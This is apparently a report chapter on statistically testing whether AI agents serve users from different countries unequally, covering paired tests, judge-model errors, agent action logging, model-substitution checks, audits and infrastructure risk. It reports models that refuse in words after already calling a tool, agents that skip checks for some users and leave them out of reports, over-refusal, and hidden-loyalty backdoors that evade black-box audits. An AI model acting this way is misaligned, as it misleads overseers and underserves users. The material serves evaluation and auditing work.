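The agent fails 80 of 1,000 tasks for country A and 62 for country B, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. Only the tasks with different outcomes contribute to this difference. If *b* = 30 tasks fail only for A and *c* = 12 fail only for B, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/1,000. For a utility that asks for 50 schedules a year, the difference would mean about one more bad schedule each year.

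The odds of failure are 80/920 for A and 62/938 for B, which gives an overall odds ratio of 1.32. The paired data give a second odds ratio, *b*/*c* = 2.5, which estimates how much the country changes the odds of failure on the same task. It is larger because the tasks differ in difficulty, and many are so easy or so hard that the country hardly matters, which brings the overall ratio closer to 1. A study should state which ratio it reports, since readers will find 2.5 far more alarming than 1.32.

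McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance between 30 and 12. If the country made no difference, each of the 42 tasks with different outcomes would be equally likely to fail for A or for B, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 18²/42 ≈ 7.7,

which gives a p-value of about 0.0055. Counting the coin tosses exactly gives about 0.008, and this exact version is safer when *b* and *c* are small. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, runs from about 0.5 to 3.1 points.

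The pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the association had compared 80 failures in 1,000 with 62 in 1,000 as two separate groups, the p-value would have been about 0.12. Some tasks are hard whatever the nationality, and a paired test removes that variation by comparing results on the same task.

The direction of disagreement, (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*), measures how one-sided the changes are, on a scale from −1 to +1. Here it is 18/42, or 0.43. It does not measure how common the changes are, and a few changes can produce a high value by chance. Three failures only for A and one only for B would give 0.5, but four coin tosses split at least that unevenly more often than not. Reports should therefore give the direction alongside *b*, *c* and the difference in failure rate.

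Running identical prompts twice shows how much outcomes vary when the country stays the same. Suppose the association repeats all 1,000 tasks for country A, and 20 fail only in the first run and 22 only in the second. That makes 42 changed outcomes, as many as between the two countries, so the number of changes is not evidence of an effect. Their direction is evidence, because 30 of the 42 changes between the countries went against A, while the changes between identical runs were almost evenly split.

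McNemar's test assumes that the 1,000 tasks are independent. If the association had written only 100 schedules and reworded each one ten times, the ten versions would tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error, a measure of a result's uncertainty. If the standard error doubled here, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 4.3 points, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. For the same reason, testers should average repeated runs of a task instead of counting each run as a separate task.

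### How many tasks are enough

The number of tasks should depend on the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose a model refuses 3% of requests from one group and 6% from another, and the testers want an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual significance threshold of 0.05. This chance is the test's power. With separate prompts for each group, the number needed per group is approximately

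*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94]/0.03² ≈ 750.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last number is the difference to be detected. The number of prompts needed rises quickly as that difference shrinks. Telling 3% from 4.5% would take about 2,500 prompts per group.

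A paired test, which tries the same request for both countries, can need fewer requests than an unpaired test to detect the same gap in refusal rates. If 4% of requests are refused only for the first country and 1% only for the second, about 430 pairs are enough to detect the three-point gap. The reduction depends on how often the same request is refused for both countries, which a small pilot can estimate.

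The association's test also involves 20 comparisons, one for each pairing of five cues with four outcomes, such as failed schedules and unsafe actions. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/20, or 0.0025. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.02 and the number of prompts per group to about 1,400. The p-value of 0.0055 from the location test would not meet this threshold.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It limits the risk of any false alarm as reliably as Bonferroni but can find more real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. This is reasonable for a first search if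 the testers repeat the most suspicious comparisons with new tasks. With either method, they have to include the comparisons that showed no significant difference.

Testers must also decide whether to spend their budget on more tasks or more runs of each task. Miller's formula separates the two sources of uncertainty. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each version, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the measured difference is

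(*ω*² + *σ*²<sub>A</sub>/*K* + *σ*²<sub>B</sub>/*K*)/*n*,

where *ω*² is how much the true difference varies between tasks, and the two *σ*² terms are the random variation between runs for each country. More runs reduce only the random variation, while more tasks reduce everything. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, increasing the runs from one to ten lowered the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. For the same total number of runs, new tasks are always at least as good. But writing a realistic pumping station takes days, and running it again takes only computing time, so several runs of each task may still be the cheaper choice.

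### Supporting a claim of no difference

A test can find no statistically significant gap and still be too small to rule out a substantial disadvantage. Suppose a provider runs 100 pairs, and the agent fails only for country A in two of them and only for country B in one. The gap is far from significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −1.8 to 3.8 percentage points, so the provider can't conclude that nationality makes no difference.

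An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The testers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They may claim equivalence only if the entire 90% interval lies within that margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure tests each side separately at the 5% level. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, 16 tasks fail only for A and 14 only for B. The difference is 0.2 points, with an interval from about −0.7 to 1.1, so the result supports equivalence if the margin is two points but not if it is one.

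Testers have to base the margin on how the agent will be used, and set it before taking measurements. Two extra bad schedules in a hundred may be tolerable if an engineer reviews each one, but not if the agent controls the pumps directly. A provider that chose the margin after seeing the interval could always make it wide enough to contain the interval. Kaplan acknowledges that he did not fix his reference margins before taking his measurements, but he reports how large a difference each result leaves possible, so readers can apply their own margins.

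A test for a difference and a test for equivalence can both succeed on the same data. In the location example with 30 and 12 failures, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant, but if the association had set a margin of three points, it would also count as equivalent to zero. That would mean the agent serves country A slightly worse, but by less than the association had decided to worry about.

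Ruling out rare failures takes many tasks. If an agent completes 300 tasks without an unsafe action, its true rate of unsafe actions could still be close to 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result. In general, a run of *n* independent trials with no failures rules out only rates above roughly 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, the association would need about 3,000 tasks for each country, all completed without an unsafe action.

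A finding of no difference also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of which was harmful. When the model could reason before answering, its answers about self-interest were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often. The experiment did not test nationality, but an operator that turns reasoning off to save money should not rely on a test run with reasoning on.

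### Errors in scoring

A program can check a schedule, but it cannot easily decide whether a written answer is a refusal or whether an explanation is good enough. Researchers usually use a judge model for this. If the judge makes more mistakes on the answers for one nationality, the results can show a false difference between nationalities or hide a real one.

Vij and colleagues found that an AI judge missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of the response. Government institutes from several countries and the European Union tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages and compared the judge with human annotators. English refusals often began with "I cannot", but in Farsi the models tended to explain themselves before declining. The annotator suggested that this may reflect politeness norms, since an outright refusal can seem rude in Farsi. A study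 that relied on the judge alone would have underestimated how often the models refused Farsi speakers.

The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the evaluations in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.9% in Farsi. Often the judge accepted a response because it began with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful details. Where the judge and annotator disagreed, the institutes used the human label in their results.

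Checking every answer by hand becomes too expensive with thousands of agent runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which people label only a sample. From this sample the testers estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of real refusals it recognises, and its specificity, the share of other answers it correctly leaves alone. They can then correct the judge's refusal rate:

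true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests in both English and Farsi. The judge has a specificity of 98% in both languages, but its sensitivity is 95% in English and only 60% in Farsi. The judge will report a refusal rate of 11.3% in English and 7.8% in Farsi. Its errors account for the entire 3.5-point gap. Putting each language's values into the formula gives 10% for both.

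The correction can make the error worse if testers calibrate the judge in only one language. Using the English values for the Farsi answers would give a refusal rate of 6.2%, and the false gap would grow from 3.5 to 3.8 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared calibration can even reverse a result. In a comparison of two models on biology questions, it made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. The study compared models, not languages, but the arithmetic is the same, so each group needs its own human-labelled sample.

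To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points, people would have to label about 140 real refusals in each language. The testers should draw the responses at random or adjust for how they chose them. If refusals are rare but the testers pick equal numbers of responses judged to be refusals and responses judged to be answers, the formula needs a further adjustment.

When both versions are in the same language, the judge may make mistakes at the same rates for both. If so, its mistakes don't create a false gap, but they make a real gap look smaller. With the 93% sensitivity and 84% specificity that Martorell and colleagues measured on 60 English transcripts, a true gap of three percentage points would appear as about 2.3.

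The nationality cue itself may also affect the judge's assessment. In the multilingual exercise, the judge flagged a Farsi story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons, but it did not flag the English version, whose hero was called Caleb. Testers can reduce this risk by replacing names and countries with neutral placeholders before scoring, though they cannot hide the language of an answer.

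Human labels are also imperfect. Some annotators in the exercise changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and only one person assessed the Farsi responses. Two people who know neither the user's country nor the judge's verdict should label each answer in the sample independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The labelers also need a category for unusable text. One of the tested models answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, which is neither a refusal nor the help the user needed.

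### From single questions to agents

Even accurate results from single questions may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matching requests with and without tools, such as a program that transfers money or opens a patient's record. Of the harmful requests that each model refused in ordinary chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe action when tools were available. The study did not vary nationality, and the prompts with tools also had different wording, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. The results differed considerably from chat even though the models made only a single decision about using tools, without the planning or memory of a full agent.

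A written refusal does not prove that the agent did nothing. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that declined a request in words after they had already called a tool to carry it out. *Mind the GAP* (2026) also treats text and actions as separate outcomes, and notes that a forbidden action may immediately have irreversible consequences. In the scheduling test, an agent might tell users in both countries equally often that it cannot shut down a pump, yet shut it down more often in one of them, and a test that scored only the text would miss this difference.

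The association should therefore run the agent in a simulated plant, record every action, and measure more than whether the final schedule is correct:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steps skipped | Compare the actions with a list of necessary steps, such as opening every log file | The agent may reach the same result by another route |
| Checks omitted | Record whether the agent tested the schedule after its last change | A check can run without the agent reading the result |
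| Time taken | Count minutes, actions and the amount of text generated | Busy servers make some runs slower |
| Unsafe actions | Write rules that flag forbidden commands, such as stopping a pump and its backup together | An agent that does very little also does little harm |

Fixed rules that flag unsafe actions avoid most of a judge's language problems, because a command to stop a pump is the same whether the user writes in Arabic or English. Gupta and colleagues used 20 such rules, including one that flagged any request for confidential patient data and another that flagged actions without a valid approval. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests, depending on the model, so testers should review a sample of flagged actions by hand.

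The number of unsafe actions is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent acts. Command R, one of the models in the study, used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and did so unsafely every time. It seemed relatively safe only because it rarely acted. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1. If the scheduling agent took fewer unsafe actions for Jordan than for Ohio, it might have been more careful for Jordan, or it might have given up sooner. The association would have to compare the number of completed schedules to find out.

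Scoring each run separately against the same list of steps and then comparing the totals for each task works better than comparing the two runs action by action. The action-by-action comparison rarely works because, if the agent opens the parts list first in one run and the logs first in the other, everything after that may be in a different order, even if both schedules are equally good. For counts and times, the testers calculate the difference within each pair and report the average difference with a confidence interval, since McNemar's test works only for outcomes with two values.

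These measures can reveal a disadvantage before it causes a failure. Suppose the agent produces equally good schedules for Ohio and Jordan, but tests 90% of the Ohio schedules and only 60% of the Jordanian ones. The omitted tests happened to make no difference on the association's tasks. In a real plant with a damaged log file or a misprinted service interval, the Jordanian engineers would be more likely to receive a schedule with an undetected mistake.

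## Finding hidden differences in a service already in use

The utility in Amman uses a service that combines a model with the provider's filters, routing, hidden instructions and account records. Any of these other parts could make the service behave differently for Jordan, even if the model passed every paired test in a laboratory. Outsiders can detect some of these differences, but usually only the provider can find the cause. Published methods for checking live services mostly use short single questions, and there appears to be no study that compares a working agent's results between accounts in different countries.

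### What a laboratory test can miss

Testers who call a model directly bypass the filters that a deployed service adds. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 this way, so its figures don't describe DeepSeek's app. A service can also route requests according to conditions that a laboratory doesn't reproduce. If a provider served Jordan from a small data centre that ran out of capacity every afternoon, and sent the overflow to a weaker model, requests from Amman would reach that model more often than requests from Ohio, even without a rule about nationality.

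A test account is usually new and empty. The utility's account may have two years of stored memories and a warning issued when an engineer asked how to get back into a locked pump controller. The same request could therefore succeed on the test account and fail on the real one.

The service can also change after the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Testing Grok a week before each incident would not have predicted it. xAI blamed employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third.

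### Comparing accounts in several countries

The association of water utilities could have members in Jordan, Ohio, Kenya and Poland repeat its scheduling tasks from their own offices, using their own paid accounts. Each member would give the agent the same folder within the same hour. If the folder contains no nationality cue and the results differ by more than chance can explain, the cause must lie in the account, the connection or the client software.

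With only one account per country, a gap between countries could come from an old warning on the Jordanian account. Running a thousand tasks on each account would not rule this out, because all the tasks on an account share its history. The association therefore needs several accounts in each country, of similar age and on the same plan, and should treat the account rather than the task as the unit when it calculates uncertainty.

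An engineer from Ohio who visits Amman can help narrow down the cause. If her usual account gives worse results there, the connection is probably responsible. Using a VPN is cheaper than making the trip, but the provider may see it as an attempt to get around an access rule, so testers should get permission first.

Testers should also record exactly how they set the location, because connecting from a country tests the whole service, while naming the country in the question tests mainly the model. *Unmanaged AI Adoption and the Risks to Enterprises*, by Hagen, Kropotov and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, reports that almost 100 models' answers about who owns Crimea varied greatly by "user location". For Ukraine, 86% recognised Crimea as Ukrainian, compared with 67% for the United States and 23% for Russia. The report doesn't explain whether the researchers connected from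 these countries or named them in the question.

Asking a service for the user's location is not a reliable way to find out what location information it has. Hagen and colleagues asked one OpenAI model for this in English and in Russian, with the same session settings. The English answer gave the location as Washington, and the Russian one gave Moscow and New York. The Russian answer also listed technical details of the connection that the English one had described as unavailable. The model probably invented at least some of this information.

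### Inspecting the client software

Developers found the Claude Code marker by reading the program on their own machines. Someone who can't read code can still compare what the program sends. The association could run the same task on two computers, one set to Amman time and the other to Ohio time, and record the outgoing requests. It would need to compare them character by character, because the marker changed only an apostrophe and two hyphens.

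This comparison covers only the data that leaves the user's machine. If both computers send identical requests but consistently get different answers, the difference arises on the provider's side. The provider may also ignore a difference between the requests. The test needs repeating after each program update.

### Repeating a fixed request over time

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten companies for more than four months by sending each of them the single letter "x" every hour. A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. These values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests:

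*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>|,

where *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> are the average log probabilities of token *i* in two neighbouring periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. They suspected a change only when *S* was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per service per year. The rate varied between companies, and they found none in OpenAI's 19 services. They could not confirm any of the changes. When they asked several companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

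Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for services that return only text. It searches for prompts where two different words are almost equally likely to begin the answer, because even a tiny change in the model can then alter how often each word appears. In tests on altered models, it was about as accurate as methods that use probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

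Neither method shows whether a change made the service better or worse, or whether it affected one country more than another. The association could send the same request from Jordan and Ohio every hour and look for a shift in the numbers from only one of them. But the numbers also depend on the hardware, so a shift may mean only that the provider has installed new processors in one data centre. A shift would still be a reason to repeat the scheduling tasks, which measure whether the quality of the work has fallen.

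### Testing which model is answering

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three models a system prompt claiming they were Meta's Llama, and this made it much harder to identify them from their answers. Style is a better clue when the models are very different. Earlier researchers had trained programs that recognised different models' writing with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used such programs to distinguish models from their quantised copies, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory, the accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

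A more sensitive approach compares many answers from a service with many from a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the version Meta had published. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect altered models. Cai and colleagues later found that its power stayed below 20% when the alteration was quantisation of a smaller model.

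Miao and colleagues propose a cheaper test, based on the fact that models favour some options even when asked to choose at random. One model may pick blue far more often than another. The test has five questions, each with a fixed set of options such as numbers, letters or colours. The researchers put each question to the official API 1,000 times as a reference. They then put each question to the suspect service 50 times, which takes 250 requests.

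For each question, they calculate

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)²/*E*,

where *O* is how often an option occurred and *E* is how often it should have occurred if both services had the same habits. Suppose the official model chose blue 700 times, green 200 times and red 100 times, while the suspect service chose them 20, 15 and 15 times. With the same habits, the suspect service should have chosen blue about 34 times and red about five times. The sum is about 26, which would occur by chance only about twice in a million tests.

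The five questions then have to produce one result. A simple average of the p-values would hide a clear difference on a single question, so Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test:

*T* = (1/5) Σ tan[π(0.5 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)], and *p* = 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π.

If four questions each have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.0001, the lowest the procedure allows, the average is 0.4 but the combined p-value is about 0.0005. The service therefore fails the test, even though four of the five questions showed no evidence of a difference.

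The researchers tried the method on 16 models, substituting each one for every other. For the four advertised models they examined in more detail, the method reached the correct decision more than 99.5% of the time using 250 requests. A test cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

That accuracy is an average over 16 cases, only one of which involved the genuine model, so it is a poor measure of how often the test wrongly flags an honest service. If the test caught every substitute but wrongly flagged the genuine model 5% of the time, the average would still be 99.7%. The researchers set the test to allow about 5% false alarms, so an association that checks 20 honest services should expect to flag about one of them, and should repeat the test before it complains.

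A model can also fail the test because its prompt or settings have changed, so a failure doesn't establish that another model is answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after small changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter answer limit, but some of these changes often made the other three models fail. After larger changes, such as a new persona, GPT-6 Sol failed every time. This sensitivity can be useful in a study of nationality, because the test might also detect a hidden instruction for Jordanian accounts. But it could easily miss a short instruction given to Claude.

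A dishonest service could recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It could also send only some requests to a substitute model. In simulations where half the requests went to a substitute, the method estimated that share with a typical error of about six percentage points from 50 answers per question, and three points from 200. The simulations assumed the share was the same for every question.

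Passing the test does not guarantee good service either. Zhang and colleagues caution that the method from Gao and colleagues tests only the samples it compares and cannot certify that a service is faithful. For example, three resellers seemed to supply the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash but did much worse on medical questions.

The test also requires a trusted reference, and a customer in an excluded country who buys through an unofficial reseller may be unable to get one. To compare countries, the association could use its Ohio account as the reference for its Jordanian one. This would reveal a difference between the two accounts, but not a weakness that both share.

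### The cue-removal check

Suppose the association finds that the agent produces a correct schedule 70% of the time when the system prompt names Jordan and 88% of the time when it names Ohio. The testers can then delete the country from the prompt and run the same tasks again. If the success rate rises to about 88%, the model could already do the work, and naming Jordan changed how it used that ability. More training on pump schedules would then probably be the wrong remedy.

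The MIT experiment included a check of this kind. Without a biography, Claude 3 Opus correctly answered many of the science questions that it got wrong or refused when the biography described an Iranian with little schooling. However, removing the biography removed the user's country, education and way of writing together, so this comparison alone does not show that the country caused the difference.

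The testers must repeat the tasks both with and without the cue. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its runs purely by chance. If the testers repeat 50 failed tasks without the word "Jordan", about 40 will succeed, but about 40 would also have succeeded with the word left in. They can separately delete an equally long detail that should not matter, such as the year the plant opened, to check whether the agent just works better with a shorter prompt.

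If performance does not recover after testers remove a nationality cue, the model may lack the ability, as with a language it has hardly seen in training. The agent may also have inferred the country from another detail, such as prices in dinars. Testers can remove such details from a simulated plant, though each deletion makes the task less realistic. They cannot delete the account's billing country, and translating an Arabic file changes more than its nationality cue.

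Even a clear recovery in the success rate does not show why the cue mattered, since a deliberate rule, an over-cautious filter or an association from the training text could each produce the same result. It also does not show that the service should ignore the country, because the agent may need to know it for taxes or safety rules. The success rate may also recover on schedules but not on control scripts.

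### What only the provider or an auditor with access can examine

A provider can calculate, for each country, how often its filters block requests, how often it uses a fallback model and how often customers repeat a request because the answer was poor. These figures can mislead if customers in different countries ask for different things. Suppose a filter blocks 1% of requests to write reports and 10% of requests to change control scripts, whatever the country. If scripts make up 10% of the requests from Ohio and 40% of those from Jordan, and the rest are for reports, the filter will block 1.9% of requests from Ohio and 4.6% from Jordan. The provider therefore has to compare requests of the same type across countries.

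The provider can also run recorded requests through the filter again, changing only the country attached to them. Outsiders can't do this paired test on real requests because they see neither the requests nor the filter. The provider would need its customers' permission or a legal basis for using their data in this way.

Some filters have written rules that an auditor can read. For example, a filter may give each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and block it above 0.8, or above 0.6 for certain countries. A filter that is itself a trained model may have a similar preference without any written rule, so the auditor would have to test the filter with matched harmless requests in several languages.

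Training data can provide evidence of how a difference arose. An auditor might find that the training examples of good answers include more refusals to Iranian users than to Americans asking the same questions. To confirm that these examples caused the model's refusals, the provider would have to train a version without them, which is expensive. Associations learned from billions of ordinary web pages are harder to trace, because each page may look harmless on its own.

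Access to the training data also helps auditors detect a planted allegiance, a hidden tendency deliberately built into a model to favour a particular person, company or state. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits without inside access rarely detected one, though they did so somewhat more often when the auditor knew whom the model favoured. Reviewing the training data worked better. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend combining such reviews with tests of the finished model, secure development systems and monitoring during use, though they consider all four approaches underdeveloped.

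An auditor with access to the parameters can also examine the model's internal activity, called activations, while it works. One common technique is a linear probe, a simple calculation for reading a piece of information from the activations. The auditor records the activations *h* in one layer during many tasks for Jordan and Ohio, then looks for a unit vector *w* for which *w*·*h* tends to be higher for Jordan. If this value predicts the country on new tasks that do not name it, the model has inferred the country from other details.

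The prediction alone doesn't show that the country affects the agent's work. To test that, the auditor can remove the direction from the activations by replacing *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*, then repeat the tasks. If the agent then checks its Jordanian schedules as often as the American ones, the information about the country probably contributed to the gap. But the direction may also carry other information, such as the presence of Arabic text, so the auditor should check that removing it does not disrupt unrelated work.

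### Open-weight and closed models

| Check | Open-weight model on the utility's own machines | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a cue and repeat the task | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Confirm which model is answering | Compare the files with the published ones | Compare answers with a separate copy | Compare answers with the official API |
| Examine internal activity | Possible | Possible on a separate copy | Needs the provider's cooperation |
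| Read filters and logs | The utility has its own | Needs the host's cooperation | Needs the provider's cooperation |
| Review training data | Only if the developer releases it | Only if the developer releases it | Needs the provider's cooperation |

A utility that runs an open-weight model itself can keep the same version for years and test it as often as it likes. But many developers publish the parameters without the training data, so the utility may be unable to trace the origin of a difference it finds. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so a utility may prefer to have a hosting company run them.

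Part of this advantage is lost when a model is used through a hosting service. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected open-weight models, which shows that published parameters don't guarantee a constant service. It does not prove that closed models are more stable, because most of the services they monitored offered open-weight models. Gao and colleagues noted in 2024 that only two of the nine companies they examined disclosed measures that could alter the answers.

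For closed models, Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can certify which program is running in them. A provider could use one to prove that customers in Amman and Ohio get the same model. The provider would have to adopt the technology and accept some loss of speed, and the proof would cover filters and hidden instructions only if the processor certified them too. The proof would not show that the model treats both customers equally well.

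### What laws and voluntary commitments require

No audit law or major voluntary commitment appears to require providers to publish success, refusal or fallback rates by users' nationality or country. The closest general rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to examine the training data for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The systems must also keep automatic logs. These duties do not yet apply, and Hagen and colleagues point out that they may conflict with data protection law, because looking for bias can require personal data.

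Even when the duties apply, they may not help the utility in Amman. The act mainly covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, and the EU's directive on racial equality does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality. A developer could therefore comply without comparing Jordanian and American customers.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Their developers must publish a summary of the training content, and developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, to check compliance. An investigation of hidden differences would need this kind of access, but the office has no specific duty to look for differences between countries.

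New York City's Local Law 144 imposes a more specific audit duty. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor compare the results by sex and by race or ethnicity every year, and must publish a summary. The law doesn't require a comparison by nationality or cover an agent that maintains pumps.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, includes outside evaluations of the most capable models. These evaluations focus on dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so a model could pass them all and still check Jordanian schedules less often than others. Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards institute NIST to write voluntary security guidance against tampering with models. This guidance would help detect a planted allegiance, but it would not cover a filter that treats nationalities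 unequally without anyone having tampered with it.

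## What it means for critical infrastructure

Operators of power grids, waterworks and hospitals have to make their own preparations for differences in AI service between countries, since audit laws are unlikely to reveal those differences. The best documented risk is sudden loss of access, which the US order of June 2026 caused. Undetected degradation could do more harm, since an operator may rely on the poorer work for years. The evidence consists mostly of official guidance, company statements and news reports, and includes only one test of agents.

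### Where operators use AI today

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as pumping water. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries, sorts uses of AI by their distance from the machinery. AI in sensors, controllers and control rooms is usually a small predictive model, such as one that recognises early signs of a fault. Large language models, the basis of most current agents, typically work in the business network, sometimes with data copied from the plant.

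A predictive model that monitors machinery has few ways to pick up nationality cues, because vibration readings don't reveal an engineer's citizenship or language. It may still work badly in a country whose climate or equipment was missing from its training data. An agent in the business network reads contracts, emails and names, so most of the findings about language models apply to it.

Operators have announced uses that include advice and coding. In 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric introduced a program that searches technical documents at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and the American health company Kaiser Permanente gave its doctors one that drafts notes from their conversations with patients. Goldman Sachs said in 2025 that it was testing Devin, an agent that writes software. None of these tools directly runs a reactor, a ventilator or a payment system, though code written by an agent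 can end up in such systems.

AI also controls some systems directly, but often through specialised models. Driverless taxis, for example, steer with models trained for driving. According to CISA, manufacturers of grid equipment build in models that predict changes in the grid's frequency. Such prediction is closer to advice than to control. The equivalent for a waterworks would be a model that predicts when a pump will fail. Hospitals also have operational technology, and the American Hospital Association (2025) recommends the guidance for AI in energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems.

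It is hard to say how many agents already control equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, states that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. But it names no plants and illustrates the risks with hypothetical scenarios, none of which involves a user's nationality.

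The experiments on nationality-dependent behaviour examined chat answers and code samples, and none documents a failure in a working plant. The closest real event is the June shutdown, which a rule about nationality caused, but its known effect was the loss of a software service. A failure caused by silent degradation might never be recorded as one. If the pump in Amman broke after a superficial maintenance plan, investigators would probably blame a worn valve rather than the plan.

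### Sudden loss, refusal and silent degradation

The table compares the three failures for a maintenance agent that a water utility uses every week. The times are estimates.

| Failure | Time to notice | Likely damage | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of access | Seconds to hours | Work stops, possibly halfway through a change | Manual procedures and a substitute model |
| Visible refusal | Minutes, if someone reads the answer | Delay, which matters most in an emergency | A member of staff does the task, and the provider reviews the refusal |
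| Silent degradation | Months or years, if ever | Faulty plans and code accumulate | Regular tests and independent checks of the work |

The June shutdown shows how access to a model can end suddenly. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian article, reports that running Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and API requests to the model failed. New sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to the user's default model or Claude Opus 4.8. A person at a keyboard would have noticed at once, but the operator of an agent working unattended at night might have found out the next morning that the agent had changed the first of two connected control scripts and not the second.

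A refusal does little damage if someone sees it and has time to do the work another way. It is more serious when an engineer needs to shut down a pump within minutes and a filter misclassifies her request as an attack. Refusals can also go unnoticed when an agent runs unattended. For example, if a second model refuses to check a script and the first agent carries on, the final report may not mention the missing check.

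Silent degradation is slow to detect partly because a single operator runs too few tasks. Telling a 3% failure rate from a 6% rate takes about 750 tasks for each country, and a utility that orders 50 maintenance schedules a year would need 15 years to reach 750. In that time its engineers may lose the skills to spot a poor schedule, a risk that CISA associates with any heavy reliance on AI.

### How small gaps grow over a long task

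If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all *n* steps correctly with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With 20 steps, a reliability of 99.5% per step gives about 90% success and 98.5% gives about 74%, so a difference of one percentage point per step becomes a difference of more than 16 points over the whole task.

| Steps | Success at 99.5% per step | Success at 98.5% per step | Gap in points |
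|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 90.5% | 73.9% | 16.5 |
| 50 | 77.8% | 47.0% | 30.9 |
| 110 | 57.6% | 19.0% | 38.6 |
| 300 | 22.2% | 1.1% | 21.2 |

The gap is widest at about 110 steps, then shrinks because the agent fails at most longer tasks for both groups. A test of only very long tasks could therefore underestimate a disadvantage, just as a test of single questions could. Reliably detecting even the 16.5-point gap at 20 steps would take about 80 schedules from each country, which is more than a year and a half of the utility's work.

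This per-step gap could come entirely from how often the agent checks its work. Suppose it makes a mistake in 2% of steps for everyone, but corrects three quarters of them for Ohio and only one quarter for Jordan. The remaining error rates are 0.5% and 1.5%, as in the table.

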